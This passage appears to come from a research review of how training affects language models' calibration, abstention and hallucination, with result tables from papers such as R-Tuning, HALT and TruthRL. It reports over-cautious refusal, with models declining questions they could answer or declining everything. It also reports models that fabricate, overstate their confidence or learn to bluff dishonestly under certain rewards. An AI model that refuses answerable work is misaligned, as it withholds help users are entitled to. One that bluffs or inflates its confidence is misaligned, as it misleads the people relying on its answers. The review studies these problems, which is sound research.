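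To test whether reward models could be responsible, the researchers used RewardBench, a dataset of paired answers in which one is preferred and the other rejected. They made two copies of a single answer and added a random high score (7 to 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the answer was a preferred or a rejected one. Differences in quality might explain the human ratings, but they cannot explain this result, because the copies were otherwise identical. When the researchers put low scores on preferred answers and high scores on rejected ones, the reward models chose the rejected answer much more often.

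### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-M changes the reward model by training it further on copied answers. Write $R$ for the reward model's score, $y_c$ for a preferred answer, $y_r$ for a rejected one, and $h$ and $l$ for high and low stated confidence. The loss to minimise is

$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

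where $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of a preferred answer and lowers the score of a rejected one.

PPO-C keeps the old reward model and adjusts its output. It scores the answer with the confidence statement removed, which gives $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores. If the stated confidence is $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model receives

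$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

An answer that scores one point above average earns an extra 0.8 points if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. The reverse is true for an answer that scores one point below average.

Neither method uses labels showing which answers are correct. This saves the work of labelling, but it also means that "good" only means well liked by the reward model. PPO-C has another weakness. Its adjustment is linear in $s$, so the highest reward always comes from stating either 0% or 100%. An honest 60% is never the best report, although it can be under the Brier reward. The formula therefore does not guarantee better calibration, and any improvement is an experimental result.

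The table shows one set of results, for Llama3-8B answering multiple-choice CommonsenseQA questions without written reasoning. In the third row, some training prompts asked for a confidence score, but the reward model was the ordinary, biased one.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
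| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative comparison because the two runs used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. Accuracy was almost the same, but ECE was nearly twice as high with the biased reward model, and AUROC was close to chance. This is good evidence that the reward model can inflate stated confidence. PPO-C lowered ECE much further, but its AUROC was no better than ordinary PPO's. It mostly lowered stated confidence and hardly helped users tell right answers from wrong ones.

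Both corrections kept most or all of the improvement in conversational ability from preference tuning. On MT-Bench, which scores this ability out of 10, ordinary PPO raised Llama3-8B's score from 7.34 to 8.00, and the corrected versions scored 8.05 and 7.87.

The evidence that ordinary PPO harms calibration is weaker. Leng and colleagues say that calibration got worse, but Llama3-8B's ECE was lower after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons with the supervised model. For Mistral-7B, the changes were mostly small and went both ways. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy with written reasoning rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, while its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every level of stated confidence, its average stated confidence was about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. Its calibration improved because it got better at mathematics, while its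 stated confidence stayed close to 100%.

### Surer of an answer presented as its own

Finished models also differ from base models in their prompt format, which uses a chat template to mark which words come from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of this template from that of training, using six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each base model was tested on MMLU, followed by its finished version, first without the template and then with it.

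On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. The template added 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE. Most of the harm to calibration therefore came with the training, though the amount of harm varied a lot between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the largest Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smallest Gemma model.

In the next experiment, the finished models judged an answer placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Each of the four options was tested as the answer. The wording was otherwise the same, but the models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 15.8 points for the probability assigned to "true", 18.1 points for stated percentages and 26.8 points for phrases such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points. A sycophantic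 model would presumably have shown the opposite pattern.

The four options exclude one another, so the confidence given to them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right.

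The researchers had inserted most of the "own" answers into the assistant's turn, and three out of four were wrong. The bias therefore comes from labeling an answer as the model's own, and the experiment doesn't show how strongly a model favors an answer it worked out itself. The bias may still matter for error admission, since a model that is overconfident in whatever appears in its own turn is less likely to retract it, but the researchers didn't ask the models to retract any answers.

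### One model, three kinds of training

Comparisons of released models mix the effects of many changes. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) instead trained three versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first version was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The second was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The third was trained by correctness-only reinforcement learning.

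The study measured the model's internal confidence by how strongly its next-token probabilities concentrated on a few options. It took this measurement before, during and after the model's reasoning. The table averages results over four sets of mathematics problems. The AUROC column shows how well confidence before reasoning separated the problems the model would solve from those it would not. The last two columns compare a majority vote over all sampled solutions with a vote among only the 10% with the highest confidence.

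| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote of all solutions | Vote of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning had the worst confidence signal before reasoning and the best one afterwards. Li and colleagues interpret its initial score of 0.320 as a weak ability to judge difficulty, but a score that far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the ranking would give 0.680, better than any other version. The model apparently tended to start out more confident on problems it would go on to fail. Once it had committed to a line of reasoning, it soon became more confident in its correct solutions than in its incorrect ones.

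On-policy distillation had nearly the opposite effect, and late in a solution the wrong attempts became more confident than the right ones. Supervised fine-tuning kept a steadier confidence gap between right and wrong attempts during reasoning, which made it useful for abandoning bad attempts early. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition for school students, stopping low-confidence attempts so that only 30% of the tokens were used raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. The same cutoff raised the reinforcement learning version's accuracy only from 21.6% to 22.9%.

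So it would be misleading to say simply that reinforcement learning helps or harms confidence. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one subject, and two of the four test sets are AIME exams with very few problems. The study did not measure the models' stated confidence or whether they would abstain.

### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured abstention directly. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The ordinary version of the training treated all the problems as solvable and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

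The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, and SelfAware contains factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" The third set came from a dataset that the researchers created by having OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unsolvable. For example, o3-mini changed a problem about the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 to one about "some positive integers", which leaves too little information to solve it.

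All four models declined less often after training, on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. The researchers call this drop the hallucination tax. The theory of scoring rules predicts it for this reward.

In other runs, they replaced some of the training problems with spoiled ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were spoiled. The first two columns show the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined, and the last two show accuracy on solvable problems from GSM8K and the harder AMC 2023 competition.

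| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | GSM8K | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to decline most of the unanswerable questions, and two of them leveled off within about 50 training steps. The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. Replacing only 1% of the training problems with unanswerable ones did little for any model, while replacing half reduced average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. At 10%, accuracy usually fell by a few points, but it fell by 7 to 10 points for the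 Qwen models on AMC 2023.

Shi and colleagues describe this as recovery, but the mixed training was a separate run and did not repair a model that had already lost the habit of abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also ended up abstaining far more often than its original 30%, so the training did more than restore the earlier rate. Some of the training data was also faulty, as about 13% of the problems o3-mini had made unanswerable failed when two of the researchers checked a sample.

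The near-perfect results on SelfAware don't establish that what the models learned from mathematics carried over to factual questions, or that they learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, as the researchers conclude they did. The solvable questions were all mathematics or closely related, so a model that had started to decline nearly every factual question would also have scored 99%. Recognising that a question has no answer is also a different skill from recognising that one doesn't know an answer that exists, such as somebody's birthday.

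### Knowledge or willingness to answer

Two comparisons come close to holding knowledge constant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 72% of MATH-500, another set of solvable problems, whether or not its training included the spoiled problems, but it declined 85% of UMWP with them and 8% without them. In the experiment by Leng and colleagues, changing only the reward model nearly halved ECE and left accuracy within half a point. At least in these cases, training changed how willing a model was to answer, or how sure it claimed to be, without much change in what it could do.

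The evidence that stated confidence and abstention change together is much weaker, because none of these studies measured both in the same models. Shi and colleagues call the invented answers confident, but their measure was whether the final answer was "I don't know". The multiple-choice tests mostly did not let the models abstain. Preference tuning can inflate stated confidence, and correctness-only reinforcement learning can suppress abstention, but showing that either does both would take another experiment. None of the studies tested error admission.

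Before-and-after designs also can't separate several possible causes. Turning a base model into a finished one involves new data, several training methods and a new prompt format, and only the format's effect has been measured separately. Abstention may have fallen because the training problems were all supposed to be solvable, or because the reward gave no credit for declining to answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems might have caused some of the same fall, and adding the spoiled problems changed both the data and the reward. Even the comparison by Li and colleagues varies both the training method and the presence of a teacher, since the supervised and distilled versions learned from a larger model and the reinforcement learning version did not.

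## Supervised training to say "I don't know"

Mathematics problems altered so that nobody can answer them can be used to train any model to say "I don't know". But whether a model should answer a question about somebody's birthday depends on what that model knows, so developers have to build a separate training set for each model to teach it when to abstain.

### Building the training data

The usual method starts with questions with known answers. The developer asks the model each question, keeps the correct answers, replaces the rest with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

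*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In the simplest version, the model counted as knowing an answer if at least one of the ten was right. The training data paired those questions with a right answer and the others with a fixed apology for being unable to answer. A second version began the known answers with a confidence statement, such as "I'm about 90% confident", based on the share of samples that were right. A third used all ten samples, so a question the model got right nine times appeared nine times with a right answer and once with a refusal.

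*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked the model each question only once. Although the paper's subtitle refers to teaching models to say "I don't know", its main version trained the model to give the correct answer to every question and then add "I am sure" if it had originally got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. The tuned models declined 87% to 99% of questions with false premises or invented concepts, compared with at most 35% for models with ordinary fine-tuning. These test sets had no answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

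### What a model learns from facts it doesn't know

R-Tuning still trained models to produce answers they did not know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and counted the 36% of questions it never got right as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

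The model learned the known examples first, so unknown ones did little harm if training stopped early. With longer training, it learned the unknown facts too and got worse at the test questions. A simple regression captured most of the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\mathrm{known}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. Training also harmed accuracy on types of fact absent from the training data, though the coefficient was only −3.0. In the most extreme case, where the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had originally known well was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end. Because the model always answered, it gave fabrications in place of the correct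 answers it lost.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The results below are shares of all test questions, for training with early stopping on a dataset in which half the questions were unknown.

| Label on unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

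Declining the same number of questions at random would have left only about 25% right, so the model was declining the harder ones. It still lost about one in six of its right answers. The relabelled version stayed 61.8% accurate on the questions it answered when training continued. These results come from a single model answering short factual questions.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. If a model can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question, it can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do is a "blind guess" that ignores the question:

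$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training label (or reward) for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and arranged for the correct option on every unfamiliar one to be B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers drifted towards an even split between B and C.

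They ran a similar test on trivia. A model trained with true answers throughout fabricated more as questions became less familiar, while one trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but these were not tied to unfamiliarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So the refusals in training need to be on questions the model can't answer. Otherwise it may only learn to decline more often in general, as it might from training that gives it a self-doubting character. Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern when the reward favoured abstention over wrong answers.

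Both papers suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model what to do when its knowledge runs out, even if nobody intended it to. Yang and colleagues saw a hint of this when they fine-tuned a model on the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, about a quarter of which it could hardly have known. Its accuracy on a set of easy questions fell from 100% to 87.7%.

### Stopping partway through an answer

When an answer has many parts, refusing the whole question also loses the parts the model would have gotten right. A biography with nine true statements and one false one is still mostly useful. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) therefore applies the training to individual parts of an answer.

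HALT first shows the base model four examples and has it write a response. It splits the response into fragments, which are single facts in a biography, steps in a mathematics solution, sentences in a medical answer and lines in a computer program. A larger model, Llama3-405B, checks the fragments against a reference answer or, for biographies, the person's Wikipedia article. Facts in a biography don't depend on one another, so HALT deletes only the wrong ones. In the other three domains, later fragments build on earlier ones, so HALT replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". It then trains the base model on the edited responses.

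A threshold $\alpha$ controls how cautious the trained model becomes. HALT samples five responses to each prompt, ranks them from worst to best, and uses $\alpha$ to select one from the ranking. A lower $\alpha$ selects a worse response, more of which is removed in editing, so the model learns to stop earlier. In one example, the task is to find what fraction of a rectangle a triangle occupies. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the training response works out the triangle's area and stops, at 0.6 it also works out the rectangle's, and at 0.8 it reaches the answer of one half. However, training on the very worst responses could leave a model with almost no correct content.

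HALT's two main measures are correctness, the share of the model's fragments that are right, and completeness, the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs. With the most cautious setting and a mixture of all four domains, Llama3-70B reached 87% correctness, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. Its completeness was 25%, about half the standard model's. Very roughly, for every 100 fragments that full answers would need, the standard model gave 47 right and 45 wrong, and the HALT model gave 25 right and 4 wrong.

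Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong statement does. The paper also combines correctness and completeness in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect answer. The table gives the scores for Llama3-70B models trained separately on each domain.

| Fine-tuning | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
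| Random cuts from the end | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Whole-answer "I don't know" | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

HALT clearly beat standard fine-tuning only on biographies. Elsewhere it mostly traded completeness for correctness. In medicine, randomly cutting responses to a similar length worked just as well, probably because everything after the first error counts as wrong and shorter answers have less room for an error. HALT looks better when completeness is measured against what the base model could do rather than against a full answer. By that measure, it scored 0.83 on coding, compared with 0.71 for standard fine-tuning.

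Another version of HALT keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them "Uncertain", so users can decide what to do with them. Leaving out the marked fragments raised correctness about as much as ordinary HALT did, and counting them kept completeness close to the standard model's.

### Refusing what the model knows

The main objection to this training is that it makes models over-cautious. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that retraining can cause indiscriminate abstention and generalises poorly. Yang and colleagues measured how often their tuned models declined to answer. The table separates questions that the original model had answered correctly ("known") from those that neither the original nor the tuned model answered correctly ("unknown"). The models were trained on questions from TriviaQA, and Non-AmbigQA was new to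 them.

| Method | TriviaQA, unknown | TriviaQA, known | Non-AmbigQA, unknown | Non-AmbigQA, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 34% | 13% | 20% | 5% |
| Simple relabelling | 48% | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| Confidence in words | 59% | 11% | 51% | 14% |
| All ten samples | 68% | 16% | 65% | 24% |

The version trained on all ten samples declined the most questions that the original model couldn't answer, but on the new dataset it also declined almost a quarter of those the original could answer. Prompting can also make a model over-cautious. On TriviaQA, telling the model that it could decline made it refuse more questions it could answer than simple relabelling did, and fewer that it couldn't.

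*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) suggests two reasons for the losses. The model may represent two questions almost identically, yet they carry opposite labels because it happened to get one right and the other wrong. Labels can also become outdated during fine-tuning, as the model may become able to answer a question that it is still being trained to decline. The order of training also matters. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), teaching models to decline unknown questions after teaching them to refuse harmful requests substantially reduced their correct answers, while the reverse order preserved them.

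### Abstention that follows the prompt

Some abstention may have little to do with knowledge. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems whose answers were all either true or false (*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*). When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, so the extra option mattered more than its wording. Adding an option had little effect on questions with four options.

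Ling and colleagues conclude that models partly imitate the surface pattern of abstention. Their best evidence is that the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined once "Unknown" was no longer available. But random guessing would get 50%, and the models' accuracy on all the problems was about 79%, which implies roughly 86% on those they had not declined, so the declined problems were evidently harder. The use of random words such as "Cerulean" doesn't rule out real uncertainty either, since one model explained that it was using that word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Still, a model that can correctly answer two-thirds of the problems it declines is abstaining too readily for many purposes.

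Instruction tuning appears to contribute to abstention. In the smaller Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions, but the difference mostly disappeared in the larger models. Ling and colleagues suspect that training doesn't distinguish between problems nobody could answer and problems that are hard for the model, because both end in the same refusal. When asked to explain their abstentions, the models attributed them to the problem at least 94.6% of the time, although every problem had an answer.

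Wording did matter in some other settings. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), a small Qwen model that answers questions about images declined 85% of the time in thick fog when the option to decline was worded to say that the image was too unclear, but only 53% when it was worded as "I don't know". Two other models responded about equally to both wordings. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which also used questions about images, found that adding a refusal policy to the prompt raised refusals by 18 to 45 percentage points in all 12 comparisons.

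### Leaving the model untrained

Xu and colleagues propose leaving the language model unchanged and filtering its answers, a method called conformal abstention. The developer collects $n$ questions with known answers and gives each of the model's answers an uncertainty score, such as one based on token probabilities. To have the system answer a share $a$ of questions, the developer sets a cutoff so that roughly a share $a$ of the sample's scores fall below it. The system replaces any answer that scores above the cutoff with "I don't know". If a new question comes from the same mix as the sample, the system will answer it with a probability between $a$ and about $a + 1/(n+1)$.

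There is also a guarantee about correctness. Let $c$ be the number of right answers in the sample and $k$ the guaranteed share of right answers that pass the filter. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{a + 1/(n+1)} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

Suppose a model gets half of all questions right, and the filter passes half of its answers but 80% of the right ones. With a large sample, about 80% of the answers that users see will be right. In a small sample, $c/n$ may differ from the model's true accuracy, so the bound is less exact. The filter also withholds a fifth of the right answers. Conformal abstention lets a developer choose how cautious to be, but caution still means losing some right answers.

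Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers that passed the filter were right. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to build and train a separate scorer that uses the language model's internal activations. With Gemma-3-4B, the scorer's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based on token probabilities alone.

### Confidence, past errors and new domains

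Most of the training experiments measured only fabrication and abstention. R-Tuning was the only one that also gave each answer a confidence score. This score combines the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure", so it mixes internal and expressed confidence. R-Tuning was evaluated by average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the share that are right at every cutoff. Average precision also rises when a model gets more questions right. Zhang and colleagues report better calibration for a variant that labelled questions by how much ten sampled answers disagreed. Yang and colleagues trained models to state their confidence but did not check whether the statements were accurate.

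None of the training studies tested whether models admit their errors. R-Tuning comes closest, because it asks the model, after it has answered, whether it is sure. But in training, "I am unsure" always followed a correct answer, so the model was not trained to recognise a wrong one.

Some of the learned caution carries over to new subjects. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, whose answers their model could not have known. The versions trained with confidence statements declined to answer 80% to 87% of them, but only 4% to 5% of 1,000 easy questions. R-Tuning's results on new subjects were mixed. On one factual dataset, it raised the average precision of LLaMA-13B from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered that of LLaMA-7B from 78.1 to 74.6. HALT's tests covered only the four domains used in training.

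Abstention may also fail to carry over to a new prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) included an instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts, to teach the model to abstain without being told. The model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero when every test prompt omitted the instruction. HALT's biography prompts contain a similar instruction. The guarantees of conformal abstention also stop holding when users start asking different kinds of questions.

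## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention and calibrated confidence

Supervised training on refusals needs a list of questions that each model can't answer, and the list goes out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning can work without this list because the model tries each training question several times and the reward depends on the results. Researchers have changed the reward in two ways. Some give different points for right, wrong and declined answers, which affects fabrication and abstention. Others have the model state a probability with every answer and score that probability, which affects expressed confidence. None of the studies described here measured whether models admit their errors.

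### Three prices for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) varies the penalty for a wrong answer, in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for abstaining. Under each scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above a certain threshold.

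| Scheme | Right | Declined | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Reinforced Hesitation | 1 | 0 | $-\lambda$ | $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ |
| Varied abstention reward | 1 | $r$ | −1 | $(1+r)/2$ |

All three studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model samples a group of responses to each question, and training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose TruthRL samples eight responses, of which one is right, two are abstentions and five are wrong. The average reward is −0.5, so the abstentions become more likely. If five are right, two are abstentions and one is wrong, the average is +0.5 and the abstentions become less likely. Under a right-or-wrong reward, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so its reward can never be above the average.

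Wei, Yang and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, both with and without web pages retrieved for each question. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Tuning here means supervised training in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to every question the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Web pages | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
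| None | No | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | No | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| TruthRL | No | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| None | Yes | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| R-Tuning | Yes | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| TruthRL | Yes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Without web pages, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 28 percentage points and right answers by 1.4. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a larger drop in right answers, from 30.6% to 24.9%, while its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%.

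The learned caution carried over to other question sets. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, the wrong answers from Llama with retrieved Wikipedia text fell from 73.0% to 15.9%, and its right answers rose from 12.5% to 15.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 83%. The R-Tuning model declined 91% of the problems, while the TruthRL model declined 3% and solved 84.6%.

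Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining and found that 0 gave the best balance. But they scored the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains for. If an abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, 51.6 to 49.2.

The grader matters too. In the main experiments, another language model judged the answers. When a simple rule-based checker replaced it, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Presumably, the checker rejects many correct answers because of their wording, which makes the expected reward for answering lower than for abstaining.

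TruthRL reduced fabrication but also made the model more confident in the answers it still gave. If a single trait of boldness controlled both, we would expect confidence and fabrication to rise or fall together.

### Setting the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, where the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model answered everything and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, at most 3% of its answers were wrong, and it declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

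They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The first step lowered right answers by one point and wrong answers by five. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowered right answers by about 25 points and wrong answers by 3.5. This is roughly consistent with the reward, because a penalty of 10 favors answering only when the chance of being right is above 91%. Judging by the difference between the two models, roughly 88% of the additional declined answers would have been right. The trade-off also appeared on medical exam questions, including a set not used in training.

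Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of these penalties. They also trained one model on all the penalties, stating the current one in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separate models. Training with one fixed penalty equal to the average worked slightly better. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had even less success with a randomly varied threshold in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their model did not adjust to the threshold and declined too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. Like Moon's attempts to teach a stated threshold by supervised training, these results suggest that making a model cautious is much easier than making its caution adjustable.

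A model that abstains on a question may still be able to answer it. Mohamadi and colleagues took the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 and asked it again each time it abstained, for up to 64 attempts. Its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Wrong answers also rose, to around 7%, but that is still about half the rate of the model trained without a penalty.

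### Models that stop answering and models that never decline

Jha and colleagues used two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, and a multiple-choice medical exam with "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
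| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the table doesn't support the paper's claim that moderate rewards consistently reduce wrong answers. Qwen's error rate fell below its starting level only at a reward of 0.3, where its share of right answers also fell by 17 points.

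Granite's collapse can be explained by its accuracy before training, when slightly under half of its attempted answers were right. The reward favors answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so if Granite can't tell which of its answers are right, its best policy is to decline every question. Qwen got about 70% of its attempts right, so it still answered most questions under the same reward.

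A model's success rate before training seems to matter for the opposite failure as well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models on logic-programming tasks and found that they switched from honesty to bluffing near a payoff ratio of $1/p$, where $p$ is the success rate before reinforcement learning. Some runs on the bluffing side of this point became dishonest, then recovered as their success rate improved. Reinforced Hesitation produced a similar recovery. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model declined 97% of easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it eventually declined everything.

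On open-ended mathematics, Jha and colleagues had the reverse problem, with Granite almost never abstaining. It declined 0.03% of the problems before reinforcement learning and none afterwards. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows now and then. Training compared eight responses at a time, so at Granite's starting rate only about one group in 400 would have contained an abstention to reinforce.

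To get around this, they first fine-tuned Granite on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. The paper says this halves the original model's errors. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, which got 66% right and 34% wrong, it is a poor trade, because wrong answers fell by 8 points and right answers by 31. The answers it did give were also less accurate (57% against 66%). Fine-tuning with "I don't know" only on questions Granite had got wrong did even worse, probably because the model was already declining about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began.

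### Scoring a stated probability

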